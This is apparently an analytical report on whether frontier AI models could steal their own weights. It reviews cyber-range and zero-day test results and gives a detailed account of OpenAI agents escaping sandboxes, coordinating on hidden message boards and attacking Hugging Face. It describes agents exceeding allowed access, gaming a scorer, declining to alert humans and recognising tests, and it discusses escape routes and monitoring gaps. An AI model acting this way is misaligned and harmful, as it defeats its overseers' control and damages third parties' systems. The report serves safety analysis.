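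A model could be rated Critical without being able to take its own weights. It could get the rating by finding flaws in copies of widely used software, with unlimited attempts and nobody trying to stop it. Neither condition for the rating includes avoiding detection or moving a file of several terabytes. OpenAI treats the rating mainly as a reason for more precautions. In August it strengthened the protection and encryption of the weights, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal uses of the model that didn't yet meet the stricter rules.

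### An illustration: ten people for three months

Suppose, for illustration, that the best model has a time horizon of 20 hours, a round number that nobody has measured. Suppose also that taking the weights would take ten skilled people three months, roughly the size of operation that RAND assigns to OC3. If each person works 160 hours a month, the campaign lasts 480 working hours and uses 4,800 hours of labor.

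The number of doublings needed is log₂(length of campaign ÷ time horizon).

| What the horizon has to match | Hours | Doublings needed | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed working time | 480 | 4.6 | 23 months | 37 months |
| Total labor | 4,800 | 7.9 | 40 months | 63 months |

Counting from December 2026, the model would be ready between late 2028 and early 2032. The choice between elapsed time and total labor contributes about as much to this wide range as the doubling time does, adding 3.3 doublings, or 17 to 27 months. An error in the starting point would matter less, since a true horizon of 40 hours would make every date only one doubling earlier.

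Elapsed time is the right measure if copies of the model can work together as well as ten people can. Each of ten copies would then do one person's share, which requires a horizon equivalent to 480 hours. If the copies can't work together, one copy has to do everything, and the model needs a horizon of 4,800 hours.

Pooling the team's hours makes an even bigger difference for larger operations. RAND's OC4 attacker is a hundred people working for a year. At 2,000 hours each, the team's work takes 2,000 hours of elapsed time but 200,000 hours of labor. If models' time horizons start at 20 hours and double every five months, they would reach 2,000 hours in 33 months and 200,000 hours in 66 months.

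Copies might also pool their work better than people do. Suppose somebody could split the whole campaign into 240 separate tasks of 20 hours each. In this illustration, today's model would complete each task half the time. If it could tell which attempts had failed and repeat them, it would need about 480 attempts, and it could run many of them at once. The gap would then be zero, because no task would be longer than those the model can already do.

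A real break-in can't be split up so neatly, because many of its steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Someone also has to decide what the 240 tasks are, which may be the hardest part of the campaign. Dean faced the same problem when he converted his five-person horizons to larger and smaller teams. A bigger team can specialise and work in parallel, but it has to include less able people and has less time to work through steps in order than a small team given longer. He was unsure how to model this, so he assumed that the advantages and disadvantages roughly cancel.

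The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face pooled their findings, so using total labor probably gives a date that is too late. Using elapsed time may give a date that is too early, though this is less clear. Ten people on a three-month campaign remember what they tried in the first week and why it failed. Copies of a model would have to write this down, find it again when they needed it, and keep the record somewhere their developer wouldn't read it.

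### What the length of a task leaves out

In most tests, nobody is trying to stop the model. AISI cautions that its estimates don't show how well these skills would work against defended, real-world systems, and it is adding active defenses to its tests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching when the model completed AISI's hardest simulated network in late 2026. David Slater, whose company Armadin sells AI agents that test clients' security, told Axios in July that testers were measuring "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities" (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). Armadin benefits from the view that public tests are inadequate, but Slater's comment is consistent with AISI's caution.

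Average scores can rise without progress on the hardest targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, compares GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate on complete attacks, which require planning and recovery from setbacks, rose from 27% to 59%. In separate tests of finding zero-days in real software and hardware, success on "Hard" challenges rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any in the top grade, "Elite". Stealth can also lag behind. The agents METR studied inside the AI companies in the spring were much better at engineering than at hiding.

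How much stealth an attacker needs depends on how long it has to stay hidden. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites the security company Mandiant's finding that, in intrusions investigated in 2025, the median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed. A human team running a three-month campaign could shorten its time inside by doing much of the work on its own computers before breaking in. A model trying to leave its own datacenter would have to do nearly all its work on machines that its developer owns and can monitor, but it might be able to do in 14 days what would take humans several months.

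According to the same paper, an attacker with plenty of time can study a target, wait for good conditions, and learn from failed attempts. An agent given an afternoon's job has little chance to do any of this unless it can leave notes for later copies or keep a process running after the job ends. A company could therefore make a long campaign harder by giving its agents short jobs and wiping their working files afterwards, even if the model's time horizon kept growing.

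Comparisons with human experts are less reliable when the system is unfamiliar, because the time an expert needs depends heavily on whether they know the software. Models have read about most public software, which gives them an advantage on tests that use it. A frontier company's own software for storing and serving weights isn't public, and a model that had never seen it might do much worse than its horizon suggests. But if the company's own model helps to write that software, it would know the software better than almost any outside attacker, and that familiarity may help it.

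Tasks of equal length can be difficult for different reasons. Twelve hours of careful, repetitive work counts the same as twelve hours of choosing between approaches that may not work, and an escape probably involves a lot of the second kind. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard. In METR's spring test of judgement, Anthropic's best models did little better than chance at picking out workable ways around monitoring. The test required very little time, so a model with a time horizon of a month could still fail it.

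Horizons are also shorter at higher success rates, which matter when an AI has only one try. *BRIDGE* (2026), which covered a range of general tasks, found that the best models of early 2026 succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks estimated to take people about 40 minutes to 1.1 hours. This 80% horizon was also doubling about every seven months.

Reliability on tasks much longer than those in the tests is close to unknown. For a model with a 20-hour horizon, the fitted curve with b set to 1 gives a 63% chance of success on a 12-hour task, the length of AISI's longest. The step-by-step formula, in which any single error ruins the task, gives 66%. No test of realistic size could tell the two apart. But for a 480-hour campaign, the curve gives a 1 in 25 chance of success, while the formula gives about 1 in 17 million.

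If the first curve is right, a model that could try a few dozen times without being caught would probably succeed, and a 20-hour horizon would already be dangerous. If the second is right, no number of retries would help until the horizon was far longer. The step formula probably underestimates the model, since agents notice and correct many of their own mistakes. The fitted curve may overestimate it, because a curve that fits tasks of a few hours may not fit tasks of several months. AISI says its tasks are too short to show how sharply the newest models' reliability would fall on longer ones. Measuring that would take tests that last for weeks, and very few experts could spare the time to set the human benchmark.

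## What current models achieve in cyber tests

Researchers test hacking skill in two main ways. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to find a weakness in one system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. A cyber range is a whole simulated network, where the model has to chain many steps to reach a goal and recover when one of them fails. Ranges come closer to what an escape would require. At the start of 2026, no model had completed any of AISI's ranges. By December, two models were completing its hardest one in almost every attempt.

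### From three runs in ten to every run

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. No model had completed any challenge at that level before April 2025.

AISI also ran Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 runs, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. It could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves an attack on industrial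 equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers that come before the equipment, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would handle the equipment.

Anthropic's lead was brief. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported a few weeks later that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs. In May, AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck, because with so few runs, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The first success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. If the improvement was real, a company's servers can hold a model that is noticeably better at hacking without the company having announced a new one.

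Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were consistently taking over AISI's simulated corporate network. AISI then needed a harder range, which it called Zero Energy.

| Model | When reported | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | not completed | – |
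| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | not completed | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Mythos 5 | July 2026 | consistently | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July and December 2026 | consistently | – | never |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | – | – | 12 of 12 |

A dash means that no result appears in these reports. GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, which an unrelated technical fault cut short.

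### A network with no planted way in

Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted by AISI for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the range was meant to test whether a model can find its own way through a company network whose designers had planned for likely attacks and had experts review the security. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and the goal was to gain administrator control over the research part.

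AISI spent five months building the range and expected it to remain a challenge for some time, but both Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra, released about two and a half months earlier, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The widely repeated figures of five hours and $50 are from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. Thesis9 also warns against comparing those five hours with the five months of building, since nobody timed human attackers on the range. Without human times, the result can't be converted into a time horizon either. AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

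Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that the model is reliable on this network, though a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. The weakest attacker on RAND's scale, a hobbyist with $1,000, could pay for about six runs at the median cost.

The models' methods may matter more for the security of the weights than their speed. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Zorz, the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. Skilled people attack unfamiliar systems by experimenting, so a developer's private software for storing weights now looks like weaker protection than it did before.

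AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so members of the public could not simply repeat the result. This is one of two features that made the test easier than an outsider's attack on a real company. Disabling the safeguards is the right way to test for self-exfiltration, because safeguards such as trained refusals are meant to stop a user from getting help with an attack, and a model that was already trying to take its own weights would probably not refuse to help itself. The public safeguards are also not always strong. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged.

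The other was a mistake in the set-up, which gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The test therefore overstates their ability as outside hackers, but it better matches the case of an agent working inside its own developer's network, because such an agent has some access from the beginning. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

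The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a blog post addressed to organisations of every kind. AISI has so far run only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so nobody can yet compare them directly with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4. Anthropic's models are unlikely to be far behind. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes that model and the related Claude Fable 5.1 as the company's strongest so far at cyber tasks. Both matched or beat Mythos 5, which could already take over AISI's earlier network consistently.

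### Flaws in real software

Even a carefully built cyber range is a simulation. Other tests ask models to break into real products. To do this, a model must find a flaw and then exploit it, which means turning it into a working attack. Many flaws are difficult or impossible to exploit, so a long list of discovered flaws is less alarming than it looks.

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and assessed finding flaws separately from exploiting them. It found a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. A well-run server has the fixes for all known flaws installed, so a model attacking one would probably need to find a new flaw as well as exploit it.

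Later models provide clearer evidence that AI can find new flaws. Epoch AI quotes Irregular's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered several zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in real products during its tests, including some in popular programs and some in mobile devices. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) describes a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI tuned for security work and released to selected customers in November. This version found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. It also reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux, the operating system that most servers run, and built working attacks from 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that takes weeks to install fixes is therefore in more danger than it was in the summer.

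Judgements about these models can become outdated within months. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, which uses data up to November 2025, found that success on its hardest self-contained tasks had risen from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60%. Irregular still thought models fell short of a fully autonomous intrusion, because they were good at individual actions but lost track of the network, drifted from the goal, and failed to change course after a dead end. It warned against treating these limits as stable. Within about five months, Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones alone. GPT-6 Astra later succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios Irregular had designed to test long attacks of this kind.

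Irregular's hardest set of tests, FrontierCyber, uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On the challenges graded "Easy", GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 14%. The grades are Irregular's predictions of difficulty, and they match the models' results poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did slightly better on "Hard" challenges than on "Easy" ones. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, and Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets".

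That conclusion seems to conflict with OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which reports that the same model defeated a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser test, opening a single file let the model's attack escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer. The results probably differ partly because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. OpenAI also used assessments led by human experts, who may have elicited stronger performance from the model than Irregular's tests did. The most likely explanation is that GPT-6 Astra can defeat some well-protected products but not the best-protected ones. Whether the servers holding a frontier developer's model weights are among the best-protected depends on the developer, and according to Anthropic, no company's protections would yet stop the most capable attackers.

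Some tests are also becoming too easy for the models. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data might have included some of the answers, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. GPT-6 Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

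### What a guarded datacenter would add

The biggest omission from all these ranges is somebody trying to stop the attack. In The Last Ones, nobody defended the network, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. Zero Energy's machines had automatic protection, but Zorz notes that no person or AI responded to anything the models did. AISI also turned off one of the operating system's built-in protections because it did not work well inside the simulation.

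This might make little difference at an ordinary company. In 2025, the median intruder went unnoticed for two weeks, more than twenty times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. The model would usually finish before anyone noticed if it were about as hard to detect as those intruders, but nobody has shown that it would be. A method based on experiments probably involves many failed attempts, which leave traces in a system's records. A frontier developer also has good reason to monitor the servers that hold its model weights much more closely than most companies monitor any of their systems.

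Irregular's tests include one of the few public measures of stealth. On its self-contained tasks, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% at attacking simulated networks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. But its score for evading detection barely changed, at 52% compared with 51%. The whole set has only 22 tasks, so the evasion score depends on a few of them, and a single new technique could change it a great deal.

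Zero Energy was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. A larger network gives an attacker more ways in but also more to search. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger at an AI company, which has a very large network and keeps its most valuable file in a few known places.

None of these tests measures an attack on a developer's own weight storage. Zero Energy ended when the model gained control of the research network. At that point, an escaping model would still have to reach the weights and copy them out. The tests cover part of what a model would have to do to get past preventive security measures, but they barely cover how it would avoid being caught partway through.

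The closest public example to an attack on a tester's own systems comes from AISI, which, according to Epoch AI, once gave a model an impossible challenge by mistake. The model tried to get direct access to the system running the test, and its attempt set off a security alert. One incident isn't enough to tell how often such attempts would be detected.

A developer could run the missing test itself. It could build a replica of the system that stores its model weights, put a worthless file of the right size there, and have a model try to steal the file while the usual security staff were on duty and unaware of the exercise. The details would have to stay private because they would help thieves, but the developer could still publish how far the model got and how long the staff took to notice.

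The attack on Hugging Face is the best available check on whether range results carry over to real networks. The day after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Epoch AI argued that five separate sets of tests had already implied that models could carry out such an attack. Epoch AI had the benefit of hindsight, but the results it relied on were older than the disclosure. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack along with a more capable unreleased model. Before the attack, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber ability, below "Critical". The same model later failed every run of Zero Energy, a hardened range, so failing such a range does not show that a model is unable to help break into a real company.

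### Why so much depends on measured ability

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

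For self-exfiltration, the reasoning can be put as a product:

P(escape) = P(the model tries) × P(it succeeds, if it tries).

A developer can keep the risk low by keeping either the chance that its model tries to copy itself out or the chance that an attempt succeeds low. If it can't show that the model would never try, it has to show that an attempt would be unlikely to succeed, which depends on the model's ability and the strength of the defenses. If the monitoring is also weaker than it looks, safety depends mostly on the model not being able to do it.

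OpenAI's results show why the first factor is so hard to estimate. After the July incident, OpenAI built tests that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a test without failures does not establish that a model will be reliable in other settings. One reason is that models increasingly recognise tests, and when a model knows it is being tested, its good conduct is weak evidence of what it does at other times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

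A successful test shows that a model can do a task, but a failed one shows only that the model did not do it with that set-up, budget and set of instructions. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different prompting, and it wants people to read its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". An argument that the weights are safe because the model lacks the ability needs evidence of the most the model can do. That evidence is even harder to get if a model deliberately underperforms, but there is no sign of that in the Zero Energy results, where the two newest models succeeded on every completed run.

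METR's judgement also concerned Anthropic's models only as of July, before Mythos 5.1 and the Zero Energy results. Those results don't overturn it, because the limits METR had found in the spring were mostly in stealth and strategic judgement, and Zero Energy tested neither against an opponent. But a developer can no longer claim that its models are unable to get through a well-designed network. The remaining evidence of limits is a flat score on a few evasion tasks, the unsolved "Elite" challenges, and METR's findings about models that are now more than half a year old. A developer that relies on these limits would have to keep measuring them, including on checkpoints it uses only internally.

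## What the 2026 escapes from test environments show

OpenAI's agents spent two months finding ways around the limits on their training and test environments before they attacked Hugging Face. Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers events from the first signs to the clean-up. METR, working with Redwood Research, studied what the agents did and why, focusing on 7 to 13 July. The two accounts differ on the agents' main motive, and neither establishes whether any weights left OpenAI.

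### From a note in May to disclosure in July

In many training tasks, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access but could download software packages from a shared internal service. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because they depended on files the agents couldn't reach. On 12 May, an agent working on one of these tasks left a note in the shared service asking whether another agent had the missing file. Other agents found the note and began using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time, but no wider response followed.

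In late June, agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On 26 June, some of them gained administrator control of the shared service. A security alert the next day led staff to the test. They found that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test.

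The agents kept going for another week. Late on 4 July, their activity crashed the service, and the staff who investigated discovered the break-in. OpenAI rebuilt the service over the next two days, erasing the messages, and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. Incident response leaders still did not know about the message board, which on-call staff had identified on 27 June.

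Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents regained internet access a few minutes after midnight on 8 July (all times here are UTC) and set up new message boards later that day. On 9 July, they took over an application that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face's own servers lasted from 11 to 13 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level control across several clusters. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out.

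Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stressed that OpenAI did not learn of its own agents' role until a week after the breach.

OpenAI was still running hacking tests on 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. They also read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. That tool had raised an alert at 12:03, more than two and a half hours before the agents read the secrets. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. The next day, they found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files, and Hugging Face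 recognised some of the logins from its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

### An attack that gained the agents nothing

Tens of thousands of agents ran in the July tests, each supposed to work alone. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

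Only a small share of all the agents took part in the attack, but nearly all of those that found the board did. Of 533 agents that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined.

Impossible tasks seem to have started much of this. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to find and use the board.

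When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack in July, it described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. Its technical report also emphasised agents looking for answers online. METR, however, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the main board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answer, so they spent most of their later effort on fooling that check.

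OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day and passed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents gave several reasons. The model found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, 66 in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials more generally, and 21 in helping other agents. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60. None of the categories was about escaping from OpenAI, avoiding shutdown or copying weights.

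The agents' behavior is also evidence against a strong drive to survive. Many volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs or make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget left, then agreed, reasoning, "Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared most about its own survival would probably have refused.

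This evidence has gaps. METR ran twelve systematic searches of the agents' transcripts for behavior such as deceiving people and evading security checks, but none specifically for attempts to reach or copy weights. It had no time to check the motive classifications closely. It also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of its analysis. Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The investigators would probably have come across a large joint project to copy the weights, because the agents discussed their other projects openly, but they could more easily have missed a few agents that considered copying them.

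The 66 agents with a general interest in infrastructure and credentials are the most relevant to self-exfiltration. They were collecting access that might be useful later, to themselves or to the group. Copying the weights would have done little to help them pass ExploitGym as they understood it. If a task gave agents a reason to make more copies of themselves, or to keep running after the task ended, collecting access in the same way could lead them to the weights.

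Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. A developer therefore can't count on some copies of a model to report what the others are doing.

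### Whether any weights left OpenAI

The blog post *But have the weights left the server*, which appeared before the August reports, asked OpenAI for enough evidence to convince independent experts that no copy had got out. It compared this with industries that must show failure rates as low as one in a million. One reader wanted lawmakers to make independent access to a company's records a condition of operating at this scale.

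The post also complained that nobody else was asking, which seems to have been roughly true. In late July, Fortune (2026) described the security company Penligent's list of eight things that OpenAI had not disclosed, such as which models were involved, how they got out and what they accessed at Hugging Face. None of the eight was about OpenAI's weights.

OpenAI mentioned weights in its technical report only when describing what it did afterwards. By 23 July, it had reportedly shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked down the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It moved the saved versions into restricted storage, removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them, and began replacing their encryption keys.

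Neither the technical report nor the accompanying blog post states that agents reached, tried to reach or copied the weights, or that OpenAI checked and found they hadn't. OpenAI did say that the incident had not affected customer data or how its products worked, but this assurance doesn't cover the weights.

METR couldn't have answered the question either, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach and everything after 13 July, including the agents' control of the research cluster. Its report doesn't mention model weights.

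Silence about whether the weights were touched isn't evidence either way, because a company might think it too obvious to mention that they were untouched, or might have legal reasons to leave out a problem. Locking the weights down afterwards was a sensible precaution whether or not there was a problem.

Other evidence suggests that the weights probably stayed where they were. The cluster that the agents controlled on 19 July supported the virtual machines in which agents' commands run, and weights are usually kept on separate inference servers. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives was 731 megabytes, and the agents were moving it into OpenAI's systems rather than out. A terabyte of weights would be almost 1,400 times as large. OpenAI investigated with help from CrowdStrike, an outside security company, and a transfer of that size should have been one of the easier things to find.

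Some details still leave room for doubt. OpenAI described only a few of the 956 secrets and did not say whether any could open a system that held weights. It removed copies from their "original research locations", which suggests that the research model's weights were in more than one place, possibly with less protection than a released product's weights. OpenAI also took until 29 July to find and shut down one last version of the model, which was in light use. There is no sign that agents had started that version themselves, but its late discovery shows that the company did not have a complete list of where these models were running six days after the reported shutdown.

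Even proof that the weights had never left OpenAI's servers would not rule out an agent running from outside. The program that runs an agent's loop and the agent's notes are both small, and a copy of them on an outside computer could use stolen credentials to keep sending requests to OpenAI's servers. Stopping all use of the research model would have cut off any copy that depended on it, but not one that used GPT-5.6 Sol, which remained available to the public.

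OpenAI could probably answer most of the question without publishing anything useful to an attacker. It could let the outside investigators who have already worked at its offices check which accounts read the weight files between May and July, and how much data left the systems that stored them. The investigators would need records that an agent with administrator access could not have changed. A government could also ask OpenAI for this information. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident by late August, and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

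### Several failed layers, or a lightly guarded test

One way to read the incident is that many protections failed against agents that weren't even trying to leave for good.

| Protection | What happened |
|---|---|
| No internet access from the sandbox | Agents got around it in May and again on 8 July |
| Separation between agents | About 1,200 agents communicated on the main July board |
| Staff response to early warnings | Staff saw signs in late May and on 27 June but let the activity continue |
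| Repair of the shared service | Agents were back on the internet within two days |
| Separation between the sandbox and the research cluster | Agents had administrator access by 19 July |

On this view, a model whose goal was to obtain its own weights would be more dangerous than these agents, because it would put the same effort into reaching them and would have a reason to hide the attempt. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that highly capable agents could now get around technical controls unless companies had proper safeguards. The slow response is also worrying, because more than eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first steps to stop the tests. At the earlier example's limit of one megabyte per second, a model could copy out about a terabyte in that time.

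But the failures in the table were not independent, because the shared service played a part in all the technical ones. Five independent protections that each failed one time in ten would all fail together once in 100,000 times, but five that depended on the same weak point could fail together almost as often as that point did. The incident is therefore weaker evidence against layered security than the number of failures suggests, and stronger evidence that OpenAI's layers were less separate than they looked.

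The other reading is that the agents defeated a lightly guarded test. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left off the safeguards that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. The agents also lacked the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's products to stay within bounds. OpenAI already had automatic monitors reading the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it had not extended them to these tests. It gave agents impossible hacking tasks and, in some cases, enough budget to work on them for days.

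Aviv Nahum, who runs the company Above Security, blamed the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents on "preventable security mistakes", and the other security specialists quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* agreed. OpenAI's later experiments give this view some support. Adding the instructions and agent software from the company's products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

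A hundredfold drop would be valuable, but it might not be enough at this scale. If it applied evenly, about seven of the 700 attackers would remain. Discoveries also spread quickly. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to extract files from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of agents were using it within hours.

The second reading also doesn't fit the events in May well. Those agents were doing ordinary training tasks, such as completing a spreadsheet, when they began leaving messages and looking for ways onto the internet. Nobody had asked them to hack anything. OpenAI also did not regard its test environment as lightly guarded. In July, it described the environment as "highly isolated", and it later wrote that it had tested and validated the sandbox. If a company can be this wrong about its sandboxes, outsiders have reason to want independent tests of the barriers around its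 weights.

The sandbox was connected to a service that could reach the internet, and a server that holds weights has less need for such a connection. OpenAI's failure to isolate its sandboxes therefore doesn't show that it would fail to isolate its weights. Its response to the warnings is more relevant, because it would also have to respond to an alert about the weights. Staff twice saw agents doing things they shouldn't have been able to do, and OpenAI didn't contain the problem either time.

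Luck may also have limited the damage. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and by early that day all eleven main coordinators that METR identified had stopped. METR thinks an unexpected outside process probably killed the agents, since they hadn't been discussing a shared deadline. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. The attack might have gone considerably further if the coordinators had kept running.

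### Cases at Anthropic and in OpenAI's other tests

The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in late July fit the second reading better. Axios reports that a "misunderstanding" with an outside evaluator had left three of its models with internet access during security tests. The models took other people's logins, planted malicious code in real software projects and searched online for poorly protected systems. These cases show what models may do to complete a test, but because the models already had internet access, they don't show how well models can escape from a test environment. The incidents were rare, at about one in every 47,000 test runs that Anthropic reviewed.

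The behavior wasn't limited to one company or one research model. Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing before release. OpenAI found that its models had used exposed logins to enter a few accounts on other services during separate tests. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI was investigating more cases in which agents had escaped containment.

One OpenAI case shows how one model's escape can help another. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access. According to OpenAI, this gave them control of the research cluster and access tokens for several internal services. The agents also created public connections that may have exposed a small part of the company's internal systems to the internet. Cleaning up after an escape therefore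 involves removing what the model left behind as well as stopping it, because later models may be able to use that material.

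## Whether an attempt would be noticed in time, and a loose copy shut down

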